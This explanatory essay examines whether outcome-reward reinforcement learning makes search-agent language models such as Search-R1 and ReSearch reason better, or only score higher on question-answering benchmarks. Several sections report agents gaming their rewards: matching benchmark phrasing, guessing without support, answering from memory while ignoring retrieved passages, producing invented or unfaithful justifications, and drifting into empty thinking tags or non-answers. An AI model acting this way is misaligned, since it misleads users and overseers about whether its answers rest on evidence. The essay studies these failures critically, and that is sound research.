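# Does reinforcement learning make search-augmented language models reason better, or only answer more accurately?

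## How search agents are trained and scored

A search agent is a large language model that alternates between reasoning in text, sending queries to a search engine and reading the results before it answers a question. Since early 2025, researchers have trained such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Most of this work uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. These agents score higher on question-answering benchmarks than earlier methods with the same underlying model. Some researchers take the higher scores as evidence that the agents have learned to search and reason. Others hold that the answers have improved but the reasoning behind them has not, and a third group finds that training strengthens some skills and weakens others.

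Much of the evidence concerns Search-R1 and closely related systems. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the training method and reports an average score 41% higher, in relative terms, than that of a standard retrieval method using a model of the same size.

### From a single retrieval to a search loop

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Those parameters hold little information about obscure subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested several models on questions about little-known people and things. Greater size helped little on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, where a version of GPT-3 answered 19% correctly and a far smaller model answered 16%.

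In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever uses the question as its query, picks the best-matching passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This works well when the answer is in a passage that resembles the question, but badly when the right query depends on something the model has yet to find out. For example, one question that Jin and colleagues use is in which city and state the singer behind the women's perfume "Curious" was born. Searching with that question finds the page about the perfume, which names Britney Spears, but her birthplace is on another page, and the model needs her name to search for it.

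Before 2025, developers handled such cases by prompting a model to search repeatedly or by training it to imitate example searches. Prompting relies on a skill the model may lack. Imitation needs many good examples, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers.

Search-R1 uses separate tags to mark the thoughts, search queries, retrieved passages and answer in each attempt. The model first writes a thought. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query, and generation stops at the query's closing tag. A program then runs the search and inserts the top three passages, and the model continues with a new thought. The loop ends when the model writes an answer. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a stock message that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink it.

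The prompt allows unlimited searches, but the program stops after four actions. In the published algorithm, an answer counts as an action, so a trace that reaches an answer contains at most three searches. The retrieved passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Newer agents can take far more actions. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, a single attempt can run to 100 tool calls.

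A trace is the full record of one attempt to answer a question. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) represent a trace as a sequence of turns. Each turn contains reasoning, a search and the evidence it returned, except the last, which contains reasoning and an answer.

In the perfume case, the trained agent's first search turned up Britney Spears and its second turned up her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. The agent then had everything the question asked for, but it ran a third search, on where McComb is, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-verification. That interpretation fits poorly with the agent's thought just before the third search, which mentions McComb, Mississippi, and then a need to find out which city and state that is. The agent may have been checking its answer or may have been confused,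 and we can't tell which from the correct answer.

### A training step

Jin and colleagues started with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They trained these models for 500 steps on the combined training questions from two benchmarks, and never gave them example solutions to copy.

In each training step, the current model produces traces for a batch of questions. It samples its words with some randomness, so two attempts at the same question can differ in their queries, thoughts and answers. A program then extracts the final answer from each trace and compares it with the benchmark's reference answer. The reward is 1 if the two match exactly after simple text clean-up and 0 if they do not. Well-chosen queries, relevant passages and sound inferences do not add to the reward by themselves. Jin and colleagues decided against training a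 second neural network to judge the traces, partly because it would require extra computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

The training step ends by using the rewards to update the model. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward each attempt received. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage more probable in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A small penalty for drifting away from the original model limits the changes.

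Search-R1 uses two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default, trains a value model alongside the agent to predict from a partial trace what reward will follow. With Jin and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the drift penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. If the prediction is 0.3 after the second retrieval and the answer is right, the next token gets an advantage of +0.7.

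Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the value model. It samples a group of traces for the same question, five in Search-R1, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the mean over enough attempts estimates the same quantity that the value model would have predicted. For trace i in a group of G traces with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

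Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, writes σ out as the square root of the mean squared deviation over the whole group, and the example below follows it.

Under the formula, an outcome reward gives every token the model wrote in a trace the same advantage, so training makes a clever query and a misreading of the passage it returned both more likely or both less likely. If all the traces in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the reward signal, however much the traces differ in quality.

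Both algorithms also limit the size of each update. They divide a token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated the trace. Once this ratio has moved more than 20% in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the update. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO stayed stable.

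Unlike an ordinary reasoning trace, a search trace includes text retrieved from Wikipedia. An update over the whole trace would train the model to produce this text, which it only needs to read. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens out of the loss, the quantity that the update minimises. The passages still influence what the model writes next, but only its own tokens contribute to the loss. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter base model fell from 0.431 to 0.343. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.303 to 0.262, although it did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven test sets.

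### Exact match and F1

Jin and colleagues use exact match (EM) both as the reward for training Search-R1 and as the measure for evaluating the trained agent. An answer scores 1 if it equals a reference answer after clean-up and 0 otherwise, and the score on a benchmark is the average over its questions. EM became standard with the reading-comprehension benchmark *SQuAD* (2016), where clean-up means ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

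F1, the companion measure, gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the words in the answer that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

EM is strict even for human answers, which scored only 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the *SQuAD* test questions. Most of the mismatches came from inessential wording, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

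Search agents answer in their own words, which widens the gap between exact match (EM) scores and actual correctness. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent much like Search-R1 and scored its answers twice, by EM and by asking another language model whether they were correct. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.6% by EM and 60.3% by the judge model. Lenient judging may explain some of the difference, but many of the answers EM marks wrong are probably correct answers phrased differently. An agent can therefore gain EM points just by learning to phrase its answers as the benchmark does.

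Other developers have varied the reward. Chen and colleagues use the F1 score, or 0.1 when F1 is zero but the trace has the right format. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, also tried rewarding format. In one setting, a wrong answer in a correctly formatted trace receives 0.2, and a right answer in a badly formatted trace receives 0.8. *SearchGym* (2026) trains on F1 and evaluates with a language-model judge, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) recommends a modified F1 reward for Search-R1. In *Rufus-Air*, a judge also supplies the training reward, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and an attempt receives nothing without at least two successful tool calls. This is meant to discourage answers from memory, but an agent can still search and then ignore the results. *Retrieval, Reward,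 and Training Protocols* (2026) finds no common standard for retrieval source, tools or search format either, so scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

### The seven test sets

Most of the studies use some or all of the seven benchmarks on which Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1. Three consist mainly of single-hop questions, which can normally be answered from one passage. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has 14,000 questions and leans towards obscure subjects, where a model's memory helps least.

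The other four contain multi-hop questions, which require information from more than one document. For the oldest, *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. One question asks for the former band of the member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" was released. The reader must identify the singer Andrew Wood from one paragraph and find his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in the other. Wood is the "bridge" between the two paragraphs. Other HotpotQA questions compare two things, such as whether two bands come from the same country.

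2WikiMultiHopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), uses templates instead of crowd workers to write its questions. It chains facts from the database Wikidata, so two "father of" links yield a question about a grandfather. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four steps in which one step depends on the result of another. Bamboogle has only 125 two-hop questions, which its makers wrote by hand and kept only if a popular search engine failed to answer them.

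Questions labeled multi-hop don't always require multiple hops. Ho and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which many HotpotQA questions needed only one, and Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could use shortcuts to solve most multi-hop benchmarks of the time. A correct answer to a multi-hop question is therefore weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than the label implies.

Search-R1 trains on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five evaluation sets test whether its skill carries over to new kinds of question. The reported average gives each set equal weight, so Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as 2WikiMultiHopQA's 12,576 evaluation questions. One more correct answer on Bamboogle raises the Bamboogle score by 0.8 percentage points. HotpotQA also includes the sentences that justify each answer, and 2WikiMultiHopQA includes the chain of facts behind it. These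 annotations could help check how an agent reached its answer, but the exact-match reward doesn't use them.

### Four traces and one reference answer

An invented example shows what the reward leaves out. The question is "Who was the first person to win Nobel Prizes in two different sciences?" and the reference answer is "Marie Curie". The model produces four traces. In the first, it finds a passage on the two prizes and takes the name from it. In the second, it retrieves the same passage but ignores it and gives the name from memory. In the third, its searches return nothing useful, and it guesses a famous scientist. In the fourth, it looks up both prizes, checks the dates, rules out another candidate and writes "physicist Marie Curie".

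| Trace | Source of the answer | Final answer | EM | F1 | GRPO advantage with EM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved passage | Marie Curie | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Memory, passage ignored | Marie Curie | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Lucky guess | Marie Curie | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Passages, compared and checked | physicist Marie Curie | 0 | 0.8 | −1.73 |

Two of the three words in the fourth trace's answer are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is still 0. The rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, which gives the advantages in the last column. (Software that divides by G − 1 in the standard deviation would produce +0.50 and −1.50.) The update makes everything the model wrote in the lucky trace more probable and everything it wrote in the careful trace less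 probable, including its correct queries and comparisons.

Partial credit would not have helped here. With F1 as the reward, the four traces score 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the smaller gap, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. F1 makes a difference only when the group also contains a lower-scoring trace. If a fifth trace answers "Lise Meitner", the careful trace moves just above the mean under F1, to +0.10, while under EM it gets −1.22, the same as the trace with the wrong name.

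The example was chosen to be a bad case, and some of the harm should average out over many questions. Guesses are usually wrong, so guessing loses reward on average. An agent that drops the unnecessary word "physicist" can keep its careful habits and earn the full reward. But on familiar subjects the agent's memory is repeatedly right, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer the passage. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) names shortcuts of this general kind, along with invented facts in traces that end in a right answer, as the main weaknesses of pure outcome rewards for search agents.

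### Accuracy, use of evidence and calibrated answering

The dispute over search agents mixes three properties that the four traces help distinguish. One is accuracy, which EM and F1 measure with the faults described above. The first three traces score equally well on EM, and the fourth fails.

Researchers measure use of evidence in the steps before the answer, and they do so in more than one way. Shao and colleagues measure groundedness, which is whether the retrieved passages support the factual content of a reasoning step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) measures faithfulness, which is whether the query follows from the thought, the thought from the evidence, and the answer from the thought. The two measures may disagree on the second trace. The ignored passage supports the name Marie Curie, so a groundedness test may well pass the trace, but a faithfulness test should fail it because the thought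 doesn't draw on the passage.

Calibrated answering means answering when the evidence supports an answer and declining when it does not. The second trace is acceptable by this standard because the model had enough evidence when it answered, whether or not it used it, but the third is not, because nothing in it justified an answer. The exact-match reward does not discourage such unsupported answers, since a refusal and a wrong name both earn 0. Unless the designers add a penalty for wrong answers, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

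## The view that rewarding correct answers teaches agents to search and reason

The case for outcome rewards is that, over thousands of questions, careful searching earns the reward more often than guessing, even though a lucky guess can do better on a single question. In the perfume question, for example, identifying the singer and then searching for her by name each make a right answer more likely, so rewarding right answers should strengthen both steps, even though neither is graded.

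The Search-R1 and ReSearch papers both take this view. Jin and colleagues write that Search-R1's training allows "autonomous query generation and strategic utilization of retrieved information". Chen and colleagues go further, claiming that ReSearch learned a way of reasoning with search that is "independent of specific knowledge or multi-hop patterns". They also report that it began to notice and correct its own mistakes, a habit "naturally elicited from the model itself", since it was neither requested in the prompt nor directly rewarded.

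### The controls in the Search-R1 experiment

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with other ways of using models of the same size. The table gives average exact-match scores across the seven test sets for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | Further training | Searches | Average EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | None | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | Reinforcement learning | None | 0.276 |
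| Standard retrieval (RAG) | None | One, with the question as query | 0.304 |
| Rejection sampling | Imitation of successful traces | Repeated | 0.348 |
| Search-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Repeated | 0.431 |

Search-R1 scored 25 points higher than direct answering, counting 0.01 EM as one point. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the whole gain, because a model trained on the same questions without a search engine scored 15.5 points lower than Search-R1. On the perfume question, that model wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

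Access to Wikipedia can't account for all of it either. Standard retrieval falls 12.7 points short of Search-R1, a gap that the headline figure of 41% expresses in relative terms. Prompting an untrained model to search repeatedly isn't enough. IRCoT and Search-o1 both do this, and they averaged 0.239 and 0.206, less than standard retrieval with its single search.

Rejection sampling is the closest control. The model searches and answers, a program keeps the traces that end in a correct answer, and the model trains to imitate them. This method has the same information as the outcome reward but uses it only to copy successes, not to make failures less likely. Search-R1's 8.3-point lead over rejection sampling looks like the contribution of reinforcement learning itself.

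That lead shrinks when both methods use the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. The traces for rejection sampling came from that version, while the agent that scored 0.431 started from the base version. The Search-R1 agent that started from the instruction-tuned version averaged 0.385, a lead of 3.7 points. The choice of algorithm matters as much. The agent that started from the base version averaged 0.350 when trained with GRPO instead of PPO, almost the same as rejection sampling.

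The comparison also lacks a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer from a single retrieval. Reinforcement learning without search gained 9.5 points over direct answering. If standard retrieval gained as much from the same training, it would reach about 0.40, and only three points could be attributed to repeated searching. Its score would probably be lower, since training and retrieval must help on some of the same questions.

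A later paper, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, comes close to supplying this control. It retrains Search-R1 with several algorithms, including REINFORCE, an older, simpler method that uses each trace's reward directly, without a baseline. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with REINFORCE made 1.02 searches per question on the three single-hop sets and averaged 0.520, compared with 0.442 for standard retrieval in Jin and colleagues' results. So training added about eight points with almost no extra searching, through better queries, better reading or better phrasing of answers. On the four multi-hop sets, the agent made 1.68 searches per question and averaged 0.354, compared with 0.200 for standard retrieval. The gain is about twice as large where a second search should help, which fits the claim that agents learn to search in steps.

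### Reinforcement learning without a search engine

Retrieved information can't explain the 9.5 points that reinforcement learning adds without search. Training may improve recall by teaching the model to write out its thoughts in a way that brings up stored facts. Or it may teach the model to give the short answers that exact-match scoring accepts.

There are signs of both. Telling the untrained model to reason step by step lowered its average score from 0.181 to 0.106, but almost doubled its score on Bamboogle, from 0.120 to 0.232. Reasoning evidently helped with those two-hop questions, so the fall elsewhere may come from wordy answers that fail exact-match scoring. If so, formatting problems lower untrained models' scores and exaggerate what training adds. But reinforcement learning does more than teach a model to copy one benchmark's style. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model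 to imitate given answers, raised the score on Natural Questions from 0.134 to 0.318 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 0.408 to 0.354. Reinforcement learning without search raised both, to 0.297 and 0.539.

The effect is larger in a larger model. At 14 billion parameters, direct answering averaged 0.227, standard retrieval 0.281, reinforcement learning without search 0.357, and Search-R1 0.479. On Bamboogle, though, Search-R1 led the model without a search engine by only 0.528 to 0.488, or five questions out of 125. A model of that size can evidently answer many of these questions without searching, which is one reason researchers have tried removing questions that models can answer from memory.

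Answers of a paragraph or more show the same pattern. In a follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained agents on ASQA, a set of long-answer questions, and scored them by F1 on both ASQA and a second set, ELI5. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.252 before training, 0.358 after reinforcement learning without search, and 0.390 with search. Training without search therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement seen with search. Because F1 counts words shared with the reference answers, some of that improvement may come from changes in the length and style of the answers.

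### Results on new sets of questions

Search-R1's lead over standard retrieval averages 13.3 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supplied its training questions, and 12.5 points on five other datasets. An agent that had only learned the habits of its training questions should do much worse on other questions. Among the five, the lead is larger on the multi-hop sets (14.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 13.8 on MuSiQue and 22.4 on Bamboogle) than on the single-hop sets (5.3 on TriviaQA and 6.5 on PopQA).

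ReSearch provides a stricter test because Chen and colleagues trained it on MuSiQue alone. They compared it with Iter-RetGen, a prompted method that alternates between retrieving and generating text. The table shows how far the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter agent led Iter-RetGen on the three datasets it had not trained on.

| Test set | Lead by exact match (points) | Lead by judge model (points) |
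|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 19.7 | 22.4 |
| Bamboogle | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The judge model's scores are some of the best evidence for this view. The judge accepts a correct answer in any wording, and ReSearch still leads by about as much as it does under exact match. ReSearch answered more questions correctly, on test sets created by different people with different methods than its training set.

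The transfer is still limited, because the questions in all of these sets have short factual answers and the agents searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia in training and testing. Larger models also didn't always do better. The 32-billion-parameter ReSearch agents scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than the 7-billion-parameter ones, both by exact match and by the judge.

Results from small models support the view less well. The 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent trained from the base model scored 0.088 on Bamboogle, while the same base model scored 0.224 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* reports a pattern that may explain this: its 3-billion-parameter agents settled on exactly one search per question, regardless of the training algorithm or how many steps the question needed. These agents improved on their untrained versions, but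 they can't have done so by learning to search repeatedly.

### Longer traces, more searches and signs of reflection

Defenders of outcome rewards also point to how agents change during training. For roughly the first 100 steps, Search-R1's output shortened sharply as the base model dropped filler words, and its reward rose slightly. After that, output length, number of searches and reward all increased together. Jin and colleagues attribute the longer output to retrieved passages from more frequent searching, so the increase doesn't show that the agent reasoned at greater length. Chen and colleagues exclude retrieved text from their count, and ReSearch's own text still grew during training, as did its number of searches.

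An agent may search more because a question needs it, or only out of habit. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO learned to search about twice per question, averaging 1.96 searches on single-hop sets and 1.98 on multi-hop sets. The agent trained with REINFORCE adjusted to the question, averaging 1.02 and 1.68. Their overall scores were close, at 0.422 for PPO and 0.437 for REINFORCE, so accuracy alone would hardly reveal the difference in behaviour.

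Some published traces show agents splitting questions into parts. In one, Search-R1 had to name the profession that the wrestler Chris Jericho and the singer Gary Barlow have in common. The agent first searched for both names together. It listed Jericho's occupations from the results, then searched separately for Barlow's and reached the reference answer, "musician".

Chen and colleagues' example of reflection comes from the training of their 32-billion-parameter agent. The agent had to name the winner of the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party is active. Its first search returned passages about a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. The agent wrote that it had made a mistake in its query, and added "political party" to the name. After the second search, it concluded that Ramírez Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party. It then looked up the Mexican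 election and correctly answered Andrés Manuel López Obrador.

The first correction is real, because the agent identified the passages as being about the wrong man and wrote a better query. The next step has less support. The second search returned passages about two other politicians and the Labor Party, but the excerpts Chen and colleagues print don't connect Ramírez Pech with that party. The connection may be in text they cut for length. If it isn't, the agent guessed the party, and any other Mexican party would have led to the same correct answer.

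Even a flawless example would not show how common such behaviour is or whether training produced it. The model in this example had already gone through instruction tuning, so it may have been able to write "I made a mistake" before reinforcement learning began. To show that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, researchers would need to count how often the model corrects a failed search before and after training, and how often the correction leads to better evidence. Chen and colleagues give one example and no counts. Other researchers have since scored large numbers of traces from the same agents for faithfulness, which tests the general claim more directly.

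### Changing the reward and the prompt

If rewarding correct answers is enough to teach agents to search, extra rewards for the steps should add little. Jin and colleagues tested this in their follow-up study by adding a format reward and a retrieval reward.

The format reward gives partial credit for a well-formed trace, in which a thought precedes every search and every answer and no text falls outside the tags. It doesn't measure the quality of the queries or inferences, but with PPO it raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's overall score from 0.303 to 0.389 and its Bamboogle score from 0.088 to 0.323. This model had not learned even the mechanics of repeated searching from the outcome reward alone.

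Larger models and instruction-tuned models benefited less from the format reward. Adding it under PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's score only from 0.431 to 0.434, and the 14-billion-parameter base model's score fell from 0.479 to 0.459. Jin and colleagues conclude that a format reward consistently improves performance, but in their results it helped in eight of twelve settings, and in only three of the six that started from instruction-tuned models.

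The retrieval reward adds a small bonus when the retrieved passages contain the reference answer but the agent's own answer is wrong. It lowered the average in three of four settings, by as much as 4.9 points, and raised it by 0.3 in the fourth. Jin and colleagues infer that the outcome reward already teaches agents to write good queries, since finding relevant passages leads to correct answers. That is a fair reading of this experiment, but the bonus was crude because it went only to traces in which the agent failed to use an answer it had found, and because a passage can contain the right name without supporting the claim. *Chaining the Evidence*, which rewards complete and correctly cited chains of evidence, reports better results than with outcome rewards alone.

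*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* tests whether the written reasoning matters. Search-R1's usual prompt requires the agent to think inside tags every time it receives new information. The alternative prompt tells the agent to use the results directly to answer, without requiring this reasoning. The agent trained with the alternative prompt averaged 0.422, compared with 0.403 for the usual prompt. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.297 and 0.289, respectively.

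These differences are small. The 0.403 comes from a rerun of Search-R1 and is 2.8 points below the published 0.431, so the change of prompt matters less than whatever differs between the two runs. With less deliberation, the 7-billion-parameter agent gained 6.6 points on HotpotQA but lost 2.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the same work, traces with more reasoning are less often correct, but harder questions probably call for more reasoning and produce more errors, and the paper acknowledges that such factors may play a part. The experiment does show that an agent can keep its accuracy with much less written deliberation, so a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the deliberation has improved.

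Under the usual prompt, the agent also began to produce more and more thinking tags late in training, many of them empty or repetitive, and its score collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. Training may have reinforced a habit that accompanied correct answers without contributing to them.

Changing the reward from exact match to F1 caused a different failure, in which the agent increasingly gave no answer, which received the same zero as a wrong one. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed roughly constant. That accuracy should have risen if the agent had been skipping the questions it was likely to get wrong, so this was not calibrated answering. A penalty of 0.1 for a trace with no answer, and another 0.1 for one with no search, stopped the collapse and brought the average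 to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 of the exact-match reward.

### Search engine, starting model and amount of training

If agents learn to search because it leads to correct answers, their searching should depend on how good the search engine is. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each of four engines. One returned random passages, and another, BM25, matched the words of the query. The other two used E5, which compares numerical representations of meaning, one with a fast approximate search and the other with an exact search.

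| Engine in training and testing | Searching behaviour | Average EM |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Soon stopped | 0.241 |
| BM25 | Increased gradually | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | Moderate | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | Moderate | 0.430 |

This is good evidence that the outcome reward shapes when agents search. The agent with the useless engine stopped searching, and the agent with the mediocre engine made up for poor results by searching more. But a good part of a search agent's score evidently doesn't depend on searching. The agent that stopped searching still averaged 0.241, more than half the best agent's score. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 0.269, close to the 0.287 scored by the agent with approximate E5.

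What the agents learned carried over to other engines. On a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the agent trained with exact E5 scored 0.265 with that engine and 0.603 with Google. The agent trained with BM25 also improved with Google, from 0.243 to 0.540. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the exact-E5 agent's score barely changed, from 0.288 to 0.293. These agents can use better search results when a question depends on a fact that can be looked up. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* likewise finds that filling gaps in the 2018 Wikipedia collection is enough to raise scores.

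The effect of the starting model fits poorly with the idea that these scores measure reasoning. Jin and colleagues compared the base Qwen2.5 model with a model of the same size that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. With PPO, the reasoning model averaged 0.344 as a search agent and the base model 0.434. With GRPO, the reasoning model's training collapsed and it finished at 0.100. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model following instructions less well, so that it rarely made a valid search call early in training. Without such calls, it had no successful searches to learn from. At 14 billion parameters and with PPO, the gap narrowed, with the reasoning model at 0.432 and the base model at 0.459.

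Jin and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model, with the format reward, on samples of between 1 and 10,000 questions. With PPO, ten questions gave an average score of 0.261, close to the 0.270 of standard retrieval, although training was unstable. The average rose to 0.373 with a thousand questions and 0.384 with 10,000. Between 10 and 10,000 questions, the score rose by 9.1 points on Natural Questions and 6.6 on PopQA. It rose more on the datasets whose questions need several steps, by 13.3 points on HotpotQA, 14.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 23.4 on Bamboogle. A few examples seem to teach an agent to run a search and give a short answer. The larger gains on multi-step questions with more training data are consistent with the agent also learning to plan its searches.

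### Larger and newer agents

Results from larger agents are harder to credit to outcome rewards, because developers now combine several kinds of training. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training agents for long searches, compares its own agent with four others of 30 to 32 billion parameters. WebDancer-32B went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and WebSailor-32B was first trained to imitate selected successful traces. Such agents may search well, but they don't show that a model can learn to do so without examples of the steps.

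Kalyan and Andrews also found evidence for reinforcement learning in long searches. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, they used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model to search legal documents. The model answered 85% of questions correctly, against 78% for much stronger general models, and did better when it could take more turns. This extends the case for reinforcement learning beyond Wikipedia, but the comparison measures only accuracy.

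Bashir and Agrawal, two researchers at the company Contextual AI, come closer to separating the search from the answer. In *Making Search Agents Faster and Smarter*, they compare the model that plans the searches before and after training. They propose a measure of how much of the relevant evidence an agent has gathered per token of text it has taken in. An agent can improve on either this measure or the accuracy of its answers without improving on the other. Their training combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to match the output of another model, and the reward favours efficiency, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. The measure also doesn't cover how the agent reasons from the evidence it gathers.

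## The view that answers improve while reasoning does not

Other researchers accept that outcome rewards make search agents more accurate but doubt that the agents reason any better. They argue that because an outcome reward does not depend on how an agent reached its answer, training is likely to favour whichever route to the right answer takes the least effort. In *MedAgent-R1*, a paper on a medical search agent, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) write that such rewards "are indifferent to reasoning quality".

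One easy way for an agent to answer more accurately without reasoning better is to settle on an answer from what it already knows and use the search engine mainly to confirm it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this prior-driven reasoning in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*.

### What follows from an indifferent reward

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose an agent answers a question from memory in a share m of its attempts and from retrieved passages in the rest. Memory gives the right answer with probability a, and the passages give it with probability b. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is

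μ = ma + (1 − m)b

and the average advantage of each route, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

memory: a − μ = (1 − m)(a − b)

passages: b − μ = m(b − a).

Training strengthens the use of memory if a is greater than b, and the use of the passages if b is greater than a. If they are equal, it favours neither on average. Suppose the agent uses each route half the time, and is right in 60% of attempts from memory and 80% of attempts that use the passages. Attempts that use the passages then have an average advantage of +0.10, and attempts from memory −0.10. If the two percentages were swapped, training would favour memory just as strongly. How well the agent reads matters only through its effect on b.

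These formulas don't include cost, so the "cheapest" route here means the one that most reliably reaches a right answer within an attempt's limits. A longer route has more places to go wrong. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time, so answering from memory works better if the memory is right 75% of the time. Developers also limit how long an attempt can run. In *Chaining the Evidence*, whose agents browse the web, an attempt that exceeds its limit on text or tool calls receives no reward.

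The argument proves that an outcome reward influences reasoning only through the reasoning's effect on the answer. It doesn't prove that reasoning gets worse. When using evidence well makes right answers more likely, b is greater than a, and the same formulas show that the reward favours using evidence, as defenders of outcome rewards expect. Only experiments can show which case is more common.

The argument is strongest for text that has no influence on the answer, such as a justification for a conclusion the model has already reached. Sound and invented justifications then receive the same reward. The reward doesn't favor invented justifications, but it doesn't prevent them from becoming more common either.

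### Measuring faithfulness

*Beyond Correctness* tests existing agents for faithfulness by checking three links in each trace. The tests are part of a project called VERITAS, which also includes proposed new rewards.

| Link | What the trace must do to pass | Main method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from the thought before it | A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges each pair |
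| Evidence to thought | The thought after a search uses the passages that the search returned | The same model judges each pair |
| Thought to answer | The last thought supports the final answer | A program checks whether the answer's text appears in the thought |

For the first and last links, the paper also uses an entailment model, which decides whether one piece of text implies another.

One of its examples of a failed evidence-to-thought link comes from Search-R1. The question asks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The first search returned a passage about the banker Walter Sachs that identifies him as the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent's next thought was that the results contained no information about her husband, and it then repeated its query word for word. It eventually answered "partner", which describes her son in the first passage.

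The scoring is looser than the definitions, which require the thought after a search to be a valid summary of the passages or a valid deduction from them. The judge is told only to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so a thought that discusses a passage but misreads it, as in the Goldman example, could pass. The text check on answers fails a correct paraphrase and passes a thought that mentions the answer only to reject it.

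The paper compares its judges with a person only on the evidence-to-thought link. One of its authors labelled 100 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 87 of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. A smaller model, trained to reproduce the judgments of an earlier Claude model, matched 91 labels (kappa 0.82), and the paper uses it for much of its later scoring. These are good results, but the comparison used only one annotator, who was also an author.

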